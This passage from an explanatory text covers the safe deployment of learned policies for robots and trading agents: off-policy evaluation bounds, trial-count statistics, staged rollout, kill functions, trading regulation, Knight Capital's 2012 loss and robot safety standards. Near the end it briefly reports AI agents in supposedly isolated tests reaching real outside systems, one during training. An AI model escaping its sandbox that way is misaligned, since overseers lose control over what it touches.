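R_i is the total reward in record i, π is the new policy and π_b is the policy that produced the records. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a record of 20 steps has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If it is half as likely each time, the weight is about one millionth. The estimate is correct on average, but it depends mostly on a few records. A robot that receives ten commands a second completes 20 steps in two seconds.

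Old records are much better for testing a small change in policy than a large one, because a small change loses less information. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions at random, and the new one picks the first action 90% of the time. The average squared weight is 1.64 per step, or about 19,800 over 20 steps. Dividing the number of records by this figure gives a rough idea of how many effectively contribute. By this measure, 100,000 records are worth only about five runs of the new policy. If the new policy picks the first action 55% of the time, they are worth about 82,000 runs.

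*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a version of the estimate that varies less but has a small bias. This version weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, since later ones could not have affected it, and divides by the sum of the weights.

In trading, importance weighting avoids one fault of a backtest because it uses records of how the market reacted to real orders. It still assumes that the market will react the same way in the future.

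### A lower bound as a condition for release

A new policy's estimated reward may be high just by luck. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore calculates a lower bound on the policy's average reward that is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An operator can then require this bound to be higher than the old policy's average before releasing the new one.

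The difficulty is that standard statistical bounds depend on the largest value that a weighted reward could possibly take, and this can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues cap each weighted reward at a threshold c. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the real one. With a single threshold, their bound is

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar{Y} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad Y_i = \min(w_i R_i,\, c)$$

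where Ȳ and V are the average and variance of the capped values, n is the number of records and δ is the allowed probability of error. With 95,000 records, δ at 5% and c at 100, the middle term subtracts about 0.009. With c at a billion, it subtracts about 90,000. A threshold that is too low also loosens the bound, because it cuts away real reward. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the records to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound, since choosing it on the same records would invalidate the guarantee.

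They tested this on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They had 100,000 simulated records of up to 20 steps, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted average was 0.191, but the largest weighted reward was about 316, so one record supplied nearly 2% of the estimate. Four methods gave very different 95% lower bounds:

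| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 |
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The reward could not be negative, so the last two bounds gave no information at all.

For their other test, Thomas and colleagues used data from a large company's website to build a simulator of its visitors, in which a policy chose 20 advertisements in succession for each visitor. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and the new policy's true average was about 0.086. With 2 million records of the old policy, the lower bound on the new policy's average was 0.077, just enough to guarantee an improvement. With 5 million records, the bound was 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for another million visitors and recalculated the bound with the added data, and the result supported keeping the new policy.

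A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day could collect 2 million records in about a week. A robot arm making ten-second attempts without a pause would need 231 days. The method therefore suits a business with many short, similar interactions much better than a laboratory with one robot.

Other methods need less data because they assume more. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) draws many random samples of the records, fits a model of the environment to each sample and evaluates the new policy in every model. The spread of the results gives an approximate bound but, like the disagreement among SPiDR's simulators, cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

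*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) replaces the weights with an assumption about smoothness. In one comparison, its lower bound rose from −0.13 to 0.85 on a relative scale as the data grew, while the bound from Thomas and colleagues stayed just below zero. According to the paper, the older method may need 10 million records to give a tight bound. But the newer method, like SafeOpt, needs a slope limit that engineers rarely know.

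Any of these bounds also becomes less reliable if the operator keeps using it to choose new policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a companion paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents an algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen standard with probability at most δ, and a version that repeats the process as data arrive. The paper originally gave 2δ as the limit on the total probability of error over k rounds. Thomas's *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017) corrects this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the limit is 50% after 10 rounds and 100% after 20, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total at 5% over 20 rounds, the operator must set δ to 0.25% in each round, and then needs about 1.8 times as many records for the same precision.

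### Actions missing from the records

If the old policy never took an action in some situation, its records contain no information about what that action would do there. This was one difficulty with the cooling plants' records. Importance weighting needs an old policy that varied its actions, so some exploration must already have been done. It also needs the probability of each recorded action, which human traders and machine operators do not write down.

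Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound remains valid even if the old policy never took some actions. Episodes that the old policy could never have produced contribute nothing to the estimate, as if each had earned the lowest possible reward. A policy that relies on untested actions will therefore look poor, and the operator will not release it.

The same calculation can underestimate harm. Suppose the old policy never drove a robot above 1 m/s and never hit anything. The new one drives at 3 m/s on a tenth of its trips and collides on every one of those. The records contain no fast trips, so the weighted estimate of the collision rate is zero, although the true rate is 10%. Capping large weights can also make harm look smaller. The engineer should instead score each trip 1 if it ends without a collision and 0 if it ends with one, then find a lower bound on the average score. The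 missing trips now count as collisions, and the bound cannot reliably exceed 0.9.

The average weight is a partial check on whether the old policy could have produced everything the new one does. If it could, the weights average 1 in the long run. In this example they would average 0.9. But a sample's average can also fall below 1 because the sample happens to miss the few records with very large weights.

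### How much a run of successes proves

Once the new policy starts running, it produces records of its own, and these need no weights. A series of clean trials puts an upper limit on the failure rate, such as the 3% for HIL-SERL's 100 successes. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

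$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SPiDR's ten trials on the Go1 without a fall are consistent with a fall rate of one in four. Even 300 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a robot that performs a task 1,000 times a day could still fail nearly ten times a day at that rate.

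If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the team needs about 475 trials with a single failure to support the same claim. But engineers usually change the policy after a failure, which means the earlier trials tested a different policy, so the cautious choice is to restart the count. If they restart it without changing anything, they will eventually succeed by luck. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and about an even chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts.

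The trials also have to be independent. If a team runs 30 trials in each of ten kitchens, and success depends mostly on the kitchen, the evidence is closer to 10 trials than to 300. The problem is worse in markets, because trades on the same day share the same conditions. A trader who wants 300 separate trading days needs about 14 months, and even then has evidence only that bad days make up less than 1% of days like those. The trader can't reliably estimate from the count how large the loss on a bad day would be.

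### From shadow mode to full use

No affordable number of trials can rule out a rare disaster, so a careful operator also limits what each failure can cost. The limits usually widen in stages:

| Stage | Robot | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running without acting | Computes commands while the old controller moves the robot | Computes orders from live prices but sends none |
| Small stakes | Low speed and force, with nobody within reach | Small orders in one stock |
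| Wider limits | Higher speeds, more objects, trained staff nearby | Larger orders, more stocks |
| Full use | Normal work, with monitoring | Normal orders, with monitoring |

In *shadow mode*, the old controller stays in charge while the new policy receives live observations and the computer records what it would have done. This reveals software crashes, slow responses and absurd commands at almost no risk. But the new policy's commands are never carried out, so the test can't show how their effects add up. If a walking policy would lean the robot slightly too far forward at each step, the old controller keeps the robot upright, and the lean never builds up into a fall.

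*Paper trading* has a similar weakness. The agent trades with imaginary money at live prices. As in a backtest, its orders cannot move those prices, and the software usually assumes that every order succeeds.

In the small-stakes stage, the policy acts for the first time, and its early mistakes do little damage. Suppose a trading policy has a fault that affects 5% of orders and loses a tenth of the order's value each time. If it starts with orders of $100,000, its first failure costs $10,000. If its first 100 orders are for $1,000 each, the fault has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once, and each failure costs $100. JPMorgan's restrictions on LOXM while it learned may have worked this way.

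Trials with small stakes cannot reveal faults that appear only at full scale, such as those involving market impact or motor delay. A team should therefore treat each increase in the limits as a new experiment and restart its count of clean trials. The harm from a failure may also grow faster than the limit does. If a robot's top speed rises from 0.25 to 2 m/s in three doublings, the energy of a collision rises fourfold each time and 64-fold overall. Requiring 300 clean one-minute trials at each of the four speeds takes 20 hours of testing, which is practical for most robots. Changing only one limit at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new failure.

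### When to stop and what to go back to

Before a trial begins, the operator should decide what will end it, because people who have spent months on a policy may be tempted to explain away its first failures. The policy should stop automatically if it breaches a fixed limit on loss, force or speed. The same should happen if its activity is far outside anything in the tests, such as thousands of identical orders, even if it has not yet lost money. The policy should also stop when its monitoring fails, since nobody would then know whether it was within its limits.

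Milder failures require a statistical rule for when to stop. Suppose the team claims a failure rate of at most 1% and will stop after two failures in any batch of 20 runs. A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 1.7% chance of triggering the rule in one batch, but a 57% chance of triggering it at least once in 50 batches. The team can accept some false alarms or wait for more evidence, but waiting lets a bad policy do more harm.

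Stopping a system has to leave it in a safe condition. Cancelling a trading agent's orders leaves it with the shares it has already bought, which can still lose value. Selling them all at once may push the price down. A robot arm can often freeze safely, but a humanoid in the middle of a step cannot.

Going back to the old policy works only if it is still compatible with the rest of the system. Other software may have changed since the old policy last ran, or the new policy may have left the system in a state that the old one cannot handle. Switching back therefore needs testing too, just as SOOPER's fallback policy has to be safe before learning begins.

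### What trading law requires

Trading firms must follow many of these practices by law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also record when each material change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

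Before deployment, the firm sets limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may hold and the number of trading venues it may use. Further controls check every order and block those that are too far from normal prices or unusually large or numerous. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated person switches it back on.

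The regulation also requires a *kill function* that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. During trading, both the responsible trader and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Once a year, the firm has to test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

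In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to a market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the rule requires controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that the ten trading firms it covered released algorithms slowly and in phases. It praised the use of small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many firms checked an established algorithm entering a new market as closely as a new algorithm. All ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but some tested their algorithms in simulations that were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions.

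In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator published non-binding guidance for national supervisors on testing, order controls and the use of AI in trading (ESMA, 2026). It draws partly on lessons from the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, according to the law firm Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Another law firm, CMS, reports in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the guidance treats automatic blocks on orders as mandatory and recommends additional warnings to traders. Under the guidance, firms that use AI should explain in their yearly self-assessment how it affects trading decisions.

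CMS also reports that firms must retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour or risk. An agent that learns from every trade could therefore need a new test after each one. CMS notes that the underlying regulation does not specifically address AI, so a firm might argue that it has tested the learning method and the limits around it, and that each small update is part of normal operation. Training in batches, as Physical Intelligence does with its robots, would avoid this argument by giving the firm a fixed version to test and approve.

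### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software release. No learning agent was involved, but a learned policy also reaches the market through ordinary software, and a mistake in installing it can do more damage than the policy itself.

To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day, Knight updated its order router, a system that divides each customer order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 it had moved the code that counted completed shares and signalled Power Peg when to stop, but it had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

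Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, beginning on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work. The servers could not receive orders for the new programme until it opened, so installing the code in stages apparently gave no evidence of how they would handle those orders. The stages limited how many servers were changed at a time, but not how much money was at risk on the first day of use.

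On the morning of 1 August, seven of the eight servers worked correctly, but on the other one the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

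From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then noticed a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic limit could have stopped almost all of the trading.

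Knight's staff made matters worse by trying to return to the old software. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so Power Peg handled the incoming orders on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would require no knowledge of Power Peg and would work equally well for a learned policy. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

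### Robot safety standards

Robot safety standards also rely on limits outside the program that chooses the actions. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop and limits a robot to 250 mm/s when a person guides it in reduced-speed manual mode. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes two ways to protect people without a fence. A robot can limit its force and pressure to levels that should not injure a person on contact, or it can slow down and stop before anyone reaches it.

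The second approach requires a minimum distance. If the person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at v_r, and the robot takes t_r seconds to react and t_s to brake steadily to a halt, they need at least

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,t_s$$

before any allowance for sensor error. With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a robot speed of 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.3 seconds, the distance is 0.89 m. As with a safety filter, the robot can keep learning behind the same limit.

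The standards also require a level of reliability that nobody could demonstrate by running the robot. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required safety controls to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming this by running the robot would take 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a failure. Engineers instead calculate reliability from the failure rates of components, and they duplicate circuits so that one fault does not disable the protection. This is possible for a simple stopping circuit, but nobody can add up component failure rates to find how often a neural network will choose a harmful action.

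Even a stopping circuit that never fails is less useful for a balancing humanoid than for a robot arm, because a heavy humanoid that goes limp may fall on the person the circuit was meant to protect.

### Keeping tests separate

A test environment is harmless only while it stays separate from the real system. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend exercise, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data on Monday morning. The desk's automatic price quotes cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added checks to the quoting system but did not consider whether similar errors could occur in its other systems.

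In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached real outside systems, as OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described that August. In September, Press Trust of India reported later disclosures, including one about an agent that reached an outside service during training.

The EU regulation requires firms to test for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading in an environment separate from the one where they trade. It defines the trading environment to include market data, databases and risk controls as well as the software that sends orders. Separating all of these matters because a test that sends no orders can still do harm by changing a shared database or overloading a risk control.

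Robot simulators present a similar danger. Many accept the same commands as the real robot so that engineers can transfer a policy without rewriting it. A wrong network address could then send a simulated experiment's commands to a real arm. A separate network and separate passwords protect against this better than a setting marked "test". Shadow mode is harder to isolate because it needs live data, so the connection should carry observations to the new policy but be unable to carry the policy's commands back.
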